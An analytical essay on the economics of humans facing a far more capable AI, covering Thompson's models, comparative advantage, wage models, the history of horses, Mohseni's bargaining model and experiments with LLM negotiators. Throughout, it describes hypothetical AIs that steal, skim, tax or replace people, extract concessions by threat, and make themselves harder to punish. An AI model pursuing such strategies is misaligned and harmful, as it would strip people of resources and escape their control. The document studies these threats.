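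The !Kung had several advantages that people might not have against a powerful AI. They could plan the ambush without /Twi hearing of it, and he had nothing to offer that would win any of them over. An AI that ran the telephone network could listen in, and it could offer one country better terms than its neighbors for staying out of the coalition. Each member of a coalition must also do his part, even though he would rather let the others take the risk. Above all, /Twi was as easy to kill as anyone else, while an AI with many copies would be harder to kill than a person.

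### Thompson's superintelligence and the threat of punishment

The economist Henry Thompson models most of these mechanisms in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more able than the best humans, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson asks when it would pay for the zinc instead of taking it, then weakens the human position step by step.

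At first, people can still punish the AI through their governments, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. Suppose stealing the zinc is worth 10 to the AI, buying it is worth 6, and stealing it and being punished is worth −5. The AI will buy if it expects punishment. People will punish only if that leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. If the theft would leave them 8 worse off and punishing it would leave them 3 worse off, they punish, and the AI, expecting this, buys. If punishing would leave them 12 worse off, they let the theft go, and the AI steals.

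The threat can therefore fail even when people can still carry it out. A city might be able to switch off the data center that an AI runs on, but be unwilling to if its hospitals depend on the same machines. The model also implies that people will leave small thefts unpunished, so an AI could take a great deal in small amounts unless people decided to punish early.

### Rival AIs

Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, and the AI earns less in every later year. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking enough to profit but too little to make people leave. People do worse than under free trade because the AI still doesn't pay for what it takes.

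Exit works only if the rivals take less from newcomers than the local AI does. Thompson assumes they do, for example because a rival needs less zinc or is more benevolent, and he accepts that exit fails if the AIs collude. People also have to be able to take their productive capacity with them, as a metallurgist can but the owner of a zinc mine can't.

For exit to protect people, rival AIs must also want to work with them. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* notes that people choose partners partly for their wealth and productivity, and AIs might do the same. Competition would then protect skilled workers better than people who cannot work. If AIs could choose among millions of interchangeable people, they would be in the position of the central players in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, and people would compete to please them.

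### A ruler with a lasting stake

In the third case, a single AI controls everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson draws on a 1993 article by the economist Mancur Olson, which compared roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit keeps the others out and can take again next year, so he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whose subjects mostly preferred his taxes to the raids of roving gangs.

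Let G be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, K what it collects each year in tax, and L what it gets in each later year if it has taken everything once and people have stopped producing much. Taxing is at least as good as plundering if

K / (1 − δ) ≥ G + δL / (1 − δ).

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this rearranges to

δ ≥ (G − K) / (G − L).

Here, plunder is the temptation, tax is the reward, and L is the fallback. The same condition applies to an AI with rivals, but L is then what the AI can still collect after people have moved.

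Suppose people would produce 100 tons of zinc a year if they could keep all of it, and one ton less for every percentage point of tax. The AI would collect the most each year with a 50% tax. People would then produce 50 tons, of which the AI would take 25 and they would keep 25. If the AI could instead seize all 50 tons once but collect only 5 tons a year afterwards, it would prefer taxing only if its δ were at least 25/45, or about 0.56. Even a perfectly patient AI would leave people with only a quarter of the zinc they would have had without the AI.

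Thompson accepts that such a ruler could be a slave-owner. He argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education as far as these raised output, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty. But the owner would also have no reason to feed people too old to work, unless letting them die made the others work less. The model also gives no protection against cruelty that raises output.

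### Payment for goods that do not yet exist

Finally, Thompson considers a case where the AI has no long-term stake either. It has a single chance to take people's goods, perhaps because other AIs are about to claim them. If people have produced a lot, the AI will steal everything, so they produce only what they need to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

According to Peter Leeson's study of late precolonial west central Africa, middlemen traveled inland to buy goods such as ivory and rubber, and they were often strong enough to rob the producers instead. The producers protected themselves by keeping little worth stealing and taking payment for goods they had yet to gather. A middleman who had already paid wanted the producers alive and able to work.

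In the model, the AI pays in advance if zinc delivered later is worth enough to it now. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI, and leaving people alone and looking elsewhere is worth 6. The AI then pays if it values zinc delivered later at least 60% as much as zinc today. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

| Situation | If the AI is patient enough | If it is not |
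|---|---|---|
| People will punish theft | It buys what it wants | It still buys |
| People can move to a rival | It takes part of their output every year | It robs them once, then a rival takes part of their output |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | It taxes them every year | It takes all it can every year |
| The AI has one chance to take their goods | It pays them in advance | It leaves them alone in poverty |

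Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse at each step, but the payoffs only partly fit this. People whom the AI pays in advance receive the full value of trade, which is more than they keep under a ruler that taxes them. It would be strange if an AI with no stake in the future treated people better than one with a large stake. The result depends on the AI being unable, in this version of the game, to take back its payment after delivery or force people to work by threatening them. Slave-owners can make such threats because they stay and watch people work, whereas the African middlemen had gone home by the time the producers started.

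### When people's output is no longer worth having

Thompson concludes that the AI would plunder without restraint only if punishment, exit and patience all failed at once. But every restraint in the model except punishment also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. He assumes it will, arguing from comparative advantage that people could do routine work while the AI did things only it can do.

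We can use the patience condition to see what happens if this changes. L, the AI's fallback, should include whatever the AI could produce with people's land and mines after getting rid of the people. Suppose that in the zinc example the AI could build machines to run the mines itself, with a one-off investment worth 100 tons of zinc, and then get 40 tons a year. It would also seize the 50 tons that people had produced in the first year. The total value of each plan, in tons of zinc, depends on how patient the AI is.

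| δ | Tax people | Plunder them | Replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42 | 53 | −23 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 62 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 95 | 310 |

The impatient AI plunders and the moderately patient one taxes, as Thompson predicts. But the most patient AI replaces people, because it accepts a large loss now for a better income later. In this example, patience protects people only when δ is between about 0.56 and 0.83. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and thinks this favors people. That is right only if replacing people would not benefit the AI even in the long run.

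He does consider an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, say by polluting. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need something the AI wanted, and this AI is self-sufficient. If they found something, the AI would learn that threatening harm is profitable, and they would be like a shopkeeper paying a gang for protection. Even when both sides gain from a deal, the weaker side may get only a small share, which Mohseni's bargaining model examines.

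### Do powerful creatures mostly leave each other alone?

A more optimistic argument starts from biology. Creatures with conflicting aims seldom wipe each other out. Some cooperate, as beekeepers do with bees, and others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other. Rival criminal gangs fight, but they usually settle into an uneasy balance, because finding new customers is easier than destroying a rival. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so it would be no reason to expect anything worse than the usual outcome.

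Some of these examples do assume that each side can hurt the other. Each gang holds back because the other can retaliate, often more fiercely as it becomes more desperate. If one gang became immune to retaliation, it would lose its main reason to hold back.

Bees and jellyfish have no such power over humanity as a whole, so their position is closer to that of people living with a much stronger AI. Bees are safe partly because people want pollination and honey, and jellyfish partly because people do not want to build on the open sea. Rainforest animals are no threat to people either, and many have lost their homes to farms because people wanted the land. An AI that needed energy, metals and space would want many of the same things people do.

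Greater capability can change whether a party destroys something or avoids it, even when it makes both easier by the same proportion. Suppose a road builder can clear a wood for $100,000 or go around it for $10,000, and the cleared land would be worth $50,000. Clearing would lose her $50,000, so she goes around. Then better machines cut both costs by nine-tenths. Going around now costs $1,000, but clearing costs $10,000 and gains her $40,000 overall, so she clears the wood.

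## When trading with the weak pays better than taking from them

Henry Thompson's assumption that a superintelligence would keep wanting what people produce rests on comparative advantage, an idea economists usually credit to David Ricardo. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if it is worse at making everything.

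### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while a human can make one unit of either.

| | A per hour | B per hour | Cost of one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 A |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 A |

The AI is far better at making both goods. But it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the human gives up only one. If the human makes B and trades it to the AI for anything between 1 and 10 units of A, both gain. If they trade at 4 A, the human ends the hour with 4 A instead of the one she could have made herself, and the AI gets a unit of B for 4 A instead of giving up 10 A to make it.

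The example has so far left out the land and energy the human needs to stay alive, which the AI could use to make A. If they would yield more than 6 A in that hour, the AI does better by taking them than by trading with her at a price of 4 A. If they would yield more than 10 A, the AI does better by taking them and making the B itself than even by forcing her to work for nothing, because it gives up only 10 A to make the B.

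Suppose the AI runs on 50 kilowatts and only a lack of energy keeps it from making more. Each kilowatt is then worth 20 A an hour to it. A human body runs on about a tenth of a kilowatt, worth 2 A an hour, so the AI would still gain more by trading if people needed nothing else. But if farming, heating and transport bring the total to 2 kilowatts per person, the AI could use that energy to make 40 A an hour, four times the most that person's work could be worth to it.

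This comparison gets worse for her as the AI improves. If the AI learns to make ten times as much of both goods with the same energy, it still gives up 10 A to make a unit of B, so her hour is worth no more than before. But it could now make 400 A with her 2 kilowatts.

### What the theorem leaves out

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by keeping to themselves, but this is reassuring only for a party that is able to keep to itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still gain by having each country make what it was relatively best at, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained.

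An AI can gain far more by taking than by trading. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI can buy a video for two hamburgers, which saves it 10 joules over making one itself. If it seized the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. If a failed attempt cost it only the lost trade, it would have reason to try whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand, but it would trade if it had no chance of success.

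Secure property does not guarantee a living wage either. The price of B can be from 1 to 10 A, depending on how the two sides bargain. If an hour's food and shelter cost 12 A, no price in that range will keep the human alive. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly objects that comparative advantage does not determine how much workers earn, how many jobs there are or who receives the gains.

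The example also assumes that the AI's time is limited. A busy surgeon hires an assistant because she can't be in two places at once, but an AI with enough chips and power could start another copy of itself. Once energy is the only limit on the number of copies, AIs and people bid for the same supply. In the example, AIs would pay up to 40 A for the energy that keeps one person alive for an hour, but that person could earn at most 10 A, so they could starve even if everyone obeyed the law.

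Finally, trading takes effort. At a price of 4 A, an hour of human work saves the AI about 22 seconds. If explaining the job and checking the result took the AI 30 seconds, it would do better to make the B itself.

### Smith: computing power will stay scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have work even if AI becomes better than them at every job, because computing power will always be limited and human brains don't use any. Suppose a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

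Critics told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He answered that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society always finds something more valuable for AI to do. This may not be enough, because AI will take on the most valuable job still waiting. If there is enough computing to do all the engineering worth more than $1,000 an hour, the AI will see the patient next. For Smith to be right, new wealth would have to create valuable work for AI about as fast as factories produced chips.

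Smith admits an exception for energy. If more energy were all it took to make more computing, starving people to run machines could be profitable. He compares this to farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. He doubts that energy is the main limit on computing, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. If he is wrong, he expects governments to step in. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he put the exception at the top and called it a reason to limit data centers by law. He also assumed that people would own the AI and receive its profits, and said this might one day stop being true.

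### Grace: the trouble with ants is that they can't talk

People who doubt that a much stronger AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the reason we don't would not apply to AI. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. Meat ants can strip perhaps 70 grams a day from an animal carcass, which she guesses is more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. By her estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, so $5 might hire them, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

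People can't hire ants because ants can't understand instructions or an offer of payment. An AI could communicate both to people. Grace adds that even a creature with no skills could trade by agreeing to stay away. If ants understood the offer, a householder could give them a plate of honey in exchange for leaving the kitchen and save herself the trouble of killing them.

That last deal is worth only as much as the trouble it saves. A householder who can poison a colony for $10 won't pay $11 for it to leave, and will pay even less if poison becomes cheaper. Communication also matters less than Grace suggests, since people don't negotiate with sheepdogs even though the dogs understand many commands.

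The ants in her example are valuable mainly because people cannot build machines that small to do the same jobs. She accepts that AI will probably learn to do everything humans do, which would leave people with less to offer than ants have now. But she points out that AI could become very powerful before that happens, and people might still be useful for a variety of niche tasks in the meantime.

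### Yudkowsky: the same resources could do more

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and works through an example, but objects that the theory takes the workers' existence for granted. An owner may do better to stop feeding a horse than to find it another job, and European settlers in America could value the land more than its inhabitants' labor.

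Yudkowsky was answering people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much to offer. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that could collect all of it, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, giving away $77. Arnault could easily afford this, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Nor would he pay $77 for a cookie sold for less elsewhere. People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something that the AI could not make with less.

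Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if an AI can build machines that do every human job with fewer resources, and if it always has a use for more energy. Even then, an AI that cared about people only slightly might leave them the sunlight, but not for the sake of trade. His disagreement with Grace and Smith is therefore partly about timing. Trade could protect people for years while chips, robots or skills are still scarce, as in the world Grace and Smith describe, but could fail to protect them once an AI can turn sunlight and raw materials into whatever it wants, as in the world Yudkowsky describes.

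### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have modeled how wages change as machines take over more work. They usually assume secure property and competitive markets in which workers earn what they add to output. The results therefore describe what people could earn if nobody took anything from them by force.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do the simpler ones, and the share they can do grows over time. Production needs all the tasks, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

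A small version of the model shows how this affects wages. Suppose there are four units of machinery per worker, and a unit of machinery does as much as a worker at any task it can do at all. Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do. If the tasks are fairly hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), then up to *s* = 0.8

output per worker: Y = 1 / (s²/4 + (1 − s)²)

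wage: w = Y² × (1 − s)².

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make everything plentiful except the tasks that only people can do. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks. Once 80% of tasks are automated, a worker is worth exactly as much as a unit of machinery. More machinery delays this, and with nine units per worker, wages don't reach their lowest point until 90% of tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

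The future of wages depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually do them all, and wages collapse however much people save. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. A shortage of some fixed resource, such as minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. Wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, even though machines could do them.

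In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) values workers by the amount of computing it would take to replace them. Once AI can do all the work on which growth depends, nobody will pay a worker more than that computing costs. He explains that Ricardo's division of labor fails here because the supply of chips can grow much faster than the number of people, so any essential task reserved for people would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing every essential task. People may keep less essential work, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, but their pay stays below the cost of replacing them.

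The share of income that goes to workers then falls toward zero. If each of 10 billion people were worth 10¹⁸ computer operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range for a human brain, all human work would be worth 10²⁸ operations a second. Workers would get at most half of all income if the world's computers also performed 10²⁸, and at most 1% if they performed 10³⁰.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI, even if they received only a small share of a huge economy. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least as much in the wider economy. But he notes that this fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy. The argument therefore depends on the same assumption as the theorem, that people are able to keep to themselves.

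He also starts from an economy with no automation. In the table above, wages at full automation are no lower than wages without machines, but they are less than half of wages at 60% automation. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian make the same objection in their *Discussion* (2025) of the chapter, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from *today's* partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive what their work is worth.

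Wages can fare better in two models from 2026. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, income from work can persist as automation nears completion if technology makes people productive enough in their remaining tasks or if capital grows fast enough. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI complements human work instead of replacing it. Wages hold up in these models when people still do something that machines do not fully replace, and an AI that could do everything people do would remove that condition.

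### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines made unnecessary. In the figures below for American farms, those for 1918 come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and those for later years come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
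| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

Over the same period, the number of tractors grew from almost none to more than four million. The number of horses fell faster away from farms, where cars and trucks replaced them, dropping from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

Comparative advantage never stopped applying to horses. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules in the fields, mostly to pull light equipment such as planters. But two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days a year, and the animals needed feed all year. It took about three acres of cropland to feed a farm horse. Americans used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fiber for people.

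Many of the animals were slaughtered for pet food. The number slaughtered this way equaled 49% of the fall in the population in 1956, but only 6% in 1940. Most of the decline in 1940 presumably came from owners breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died. A population can shrink a great deal without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Horse numbers later recovered to about 5.3 million in 1999, and people kept nearly all of these horses for recreation rather than work.

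People, like horses, need land and energy that someone else could use more profitably. But unlike horses, which never owned the three acres that fed them, people can own land, refuse to work, buy things and vote to tax the machines that compete with them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that people will escape the horses' fate because they control the wealth that AI will create and will spend it on human pursuits.

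This is a good reply if humans own the AI, at least for those who own a share or whose governments tax the owners. It is much weaker if the AI acts for itself. Property and votes protect people only while the stronger party respects them or fears the consequences of ignoring them. Being a customer helps only if the seller wants what the customer pays with, and an AI that uses its output to build more machines doesn't need customers with money the way a carmaker does.

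## How the gains are divided when one side no longer needs the other

Comparative advantage creates a range of prices at which both sides gain from trading, and they settle on a price within that range by bargaining. Economists often predict the outcome with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

### Nash's rule

Under Nash's rule, a party's gain from a deal is whatever it gets above its disagreement point. The rule selects the deal with the largest product of the two gains. For a given total, the product is larger when the gains are more equal. Gains of 30 and 30 give 900, for example, while gains of 50 and 10 give 500.

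Suppose a human and an AI can produce 100 together, and each would have 20 if they failed to agree. If the human gets x, her gain is x − 20 and the AI's is 80 − x, and the product of these gains is largest when x is 50. Now suppose the human's fallback drops to zero, perhaps because the AI has bought the field she used to farm. The two can still produce 100, but she now gets only 40. If the field also raises the AI's fallback to 40, she gets 30.

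| Human's fallback | AI's fallback | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the first and last rows, the pair gains 60 by agreeing and splits it equally. She ends up with less in the last row than in the first only because she would have less without an agreement.

A later version of the rule accounts for one side bargaining better than the other. In this example, the AI's bargaining power p is the fraction of the joint gain it takes, so p is 0.5 in the table. If p were 0.9 in the first row, the human would get 26, and as p approached 1 she would get barely more than her fallback of 20. Mohseni uses p to represent advantages the fallbacks leave out, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

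This applies even if the two sides never explicitly negotiate, as long as each affects the other and their division of the gains depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

### How much an AI without care would leave to people

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials available.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
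| Human share, x | The fraction of resources that people get, with the rest going to the AI |
| Capability, κ | How much the AI produces toward its goal from each unit of resources |
| Independence, θ | The share of its full output that the AI could produce without human cooperation |
| Cost of conflict to humans | The fraction of their pre-AI well-being that people would lose if bargaining failed |
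| Cost of conflict to the AI, γ | The output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| Bargaining power, p | The AI's advantage in bargaining, from 0 to 1 |

Before AI, people had all the resources but used them less productively. If AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, the share h that people need to live as well as before is only a tenth.

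Now take an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. If it kept everything and worked alone, it would produce κθ. If it left people a share x and they cooperated, it would produce κ(1 − x). Cooperation is better for the AI only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People are better off than before AI only if x is larger than h. Some share can satisfy both sides only if

θ < 1 − h.

So if people need a tenth of the resources, exchange can keep them above their pre-AI baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.9. In the table below, the AI's maximum output with all the resources is 100.

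| Independence | AI's output alone | AI's output if people keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 |

The share also has to be large enough to keep people working and their institutions running, or the AI loses their cooperation. If that takes more than h, the larger figure replaces h in the condition.

The AI's capability doesn't affect these comparisons, because making it a thousand times more capable would multiply every number in the table by a thousand. An extremely capable AI that still needed people to run its power stations could therefore have good reason to keep them prosperous, while a much less capable one that needed nobody would have no such reason. So Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, as well as how capable it is.

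Under this condition, growth lets exchange work at higher levels of independence, within limits. If AI made human resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1% of them, and exchange could work until independence reached 0.99. But people cannot live on ever smaller amounts of land, food and energy. At full independence, any share left to people is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them, so growth gives it no reason to keep them.

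The model assumes that the AI's output rises in proportion to its resources. It probably rises more slowly, since each added unit of resources usually adds less output than the one before. This changes the numbers more than the conclusion. If output rose with the square root of resources, an AI that was 90% independent could leave people 19% of the resources, instead of 10%, without ending up worse off. A fully independent AI still couldn't leave them anything without ending up worse off.

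### When people can do damage

An AI that could manage alone might still leave people something if they could hurt it. Suppose its independence is 0.95, so it could produce 95 units alone, but people could destroy 10 of those units if bargaining failed, leaving it with 85. The AI would prefer to leave people the tenth they need, because it would then keep 90.

In general, the most that such an AI will leave to people is

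1 − θ + γ,

which adds together what it would lose without their cooperation and what they could destroy. People can stay above their baseline only if this sum is larger than the share they need.

Here people are like the gang that charged a shopkeeper $300 a week. The AI gives people a share to avoid being harmed and would be better off if they did not exist, so Mohseni does not count this as mutualism. The AI would also have a strong incentive to make itself harder to harm, by moving its data centers underground or spreading them across more countries.

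Even if it did neither, growth in the AI's output would weaken the threat. If its full output rose from 100 to 10,000, γ would fall from 0.1 to 0.001, and people would need to be able to do a hundred times as much damage to keep the same leverage. This is the only part of these conditions where capability matters directly.

### Needed, but worse off than before

The condition on independence shows when a good deal for people is possible, but an AI with enough bargaining power doesn't have to offer it. It only has to give people enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them.

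Suppose people would lose half their pre-AI well-being if bargaining failed, and the AI must leave them 5% of resources to keep them working. If resources are ten times as productive as before, that 5% gives them about 62% of their old well-being under Mohseni's formula. They accept because refusing would leave them with 50%. People can end up worse off than before in this way even if the AI's independence is zero and it can produce nothing without them. Similarly, a company that has bought all the farmland in a valley may need every miner it employs and still pay them less than they used to earn from farming.

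A better fallback would help people. If they lost only 20% of their old well-being when talks failed, the AI would have to leave them with at least 80% of it.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its quantities. The condition for a mutually beneficial exchange held in 62.3% of them, but people ended up above their baseline in only 36.8%. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He also traced one possible path on which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to humans all rise together. People need a third of the resources on this path, so exchange could in principle work until the AI was 67% independent, but it stops working at about 34%.

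Nash's rule may not describe how people and an AI would divide things. The limit of 1 − θ holds under any rule, because it follows from what an AI that doesn't care about people would accept. But the rule does affect how far below that limit people end up.

### When a stronger AI bargains with a weaker one

Experiments in which AI models bargain for people provide some early evidence on whether a more capable bargainer gets more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude trade belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

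Every agent in that run used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods, and in two of those runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is more than a fifth of the median price, which was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

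The employees did not seem to notice, rating the deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the price.

This was a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered, with little at stake. But a person who made no deal kept her bike or her money whichever model represented her, so the price gap is a fairly direct measure of bargaining power. If people can't tell when they are getting a bad deal from a model one size up, they are unlikely to do better against something far more capable.

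Earlier models produced similar gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents bargain over cars, houses and electronics. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak buyers paid up to about 2% more, and weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a larger study, complicates this. It ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When two OpenAI models negotiated, the more capable one took more of the profit in either role. GPT-5.2 got about 65% when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. It did better as a seller partly by holding out longer.

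Between companies, however, capability rank did not predict the split. Alibaba's top model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other two companies' top models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% in the same position. Liang and Xu suspect that differences in training explain the gap but could not identify which ones mattered.

Patience mattered most. The researchers told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. In negotiations between copies of the same model, patient buyers facing impatient sellers took 71% of the profit, while impatient buyers facing patient sellers took 40%. The experiment's main factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. Theory predicts that selfish buyers would take 91% and 13% in these two cases, so the models divided the profit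 more evenly than selfish bargainers should.

Those agents all had a fallback of zero, so the study did not test what happens when one side can do better without a deal. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied this in *LLM Rationalis?*, using a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. When neither side had an advantage, people typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then gave one side or both a strong or weak alternative and more or less time pressure, and had four small OpenAI models negotiate. These advantages mostly did not affect the models' prices, many of which were at one end of the range regardless of which side was in the stronger position.

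Newer models have related weaknesses. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models accurately worked out what the other side wanted, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers largely decided the outcome. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that better information about the other side did not reliably bring in more money. Friendly signals from the other side led models to concede too much.

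Current models often fail to use the leverage they have, which gives some protection to whoever bargains against them. This protection may not last, because companies that use AI to buy and sell will pay for models that bargain better. It also would not help people against a fully independent AI, which would have no need to bargain because it would need nothing from them.

### Suppliers who can undercut each other

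So far we have treated people as a single bargainer, but an AI could usually choose whom to deal with. Suppose it needs chips that are worth 100 to it, and either of two countries could supply them. Each country would have 30 if it were left out. If the first asks for 60, the second can ask for 59, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 30. The winner then gets no more than it would have had without a deal, even though the AI cannot do without the chips. Mohseni proves that this holds for two or more identical suppliers, however much the AI depends on what they sell.

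The two countries would keep their leverage only if they sold jointly or if one of them controlled something the other couldn't make. Governments that restrict the sale of advanced chips or control access to data centers are trying to hold this kind of chokepoint. The leverage then belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, and other people benefit only if that group shares the gains.

In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95% already depend on the AI caring about them when it is only half independent. Most of this gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Undercutting partly supports the first assumption, since an AI can replace an ordinary worker much more easily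 than the only supplier of its chips.

### Would competition among AIs help?

If workers lose by competing for an AI, they might gain from AIs competing for them. Suppose two AIs each want to work with people, but only one can. Each could produce 100 with all the resources and human cooperation, or 70 without that cooperation. The one that loses out gets 70, so both keep raising their offers until people receive 30. People do very well if they need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before.

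Competition therefore solves the problem of bargaining power, because people get the full value of their cooperation. But it can't raise that value. Once each AI could produce 98 alone, the bidding would stop at 2, a fifth of what people need, no matter how many AIs were bidding. And if the bidders were copies of one model, or one company ran them all, they might not bid against each other at all.

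### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that doesn't need people might also have no reason to bother them. Barnett (2024) argues in the post *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it that as people become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less to gain by it. He writes that people in rich countries have no reason to work against hunter-gatherers because hunter-gatherers almost never get in their way, but that this would change if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

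Barnett acknowledges that people might instead end up like wild animals, which humans kill as a side effect of clearing forests. He gives three reasons to expect better. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements, which animals can't. AIs might adopt rules protecting less capable agents because each of them could one day be overtaken, much as people protect the old partly because they expect to become old. And people might enhance their own abilities, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

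Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, mutualism would end, but people would keep their baseline even when bargaining failed. The disagreement is over whether the AI would want what people have, as farmers and herders wanted the hunter-gatherers' land and took most of it. An AI with a limited goal might stop once it had enough, but one that could always use more energy and materials would never reach that point.

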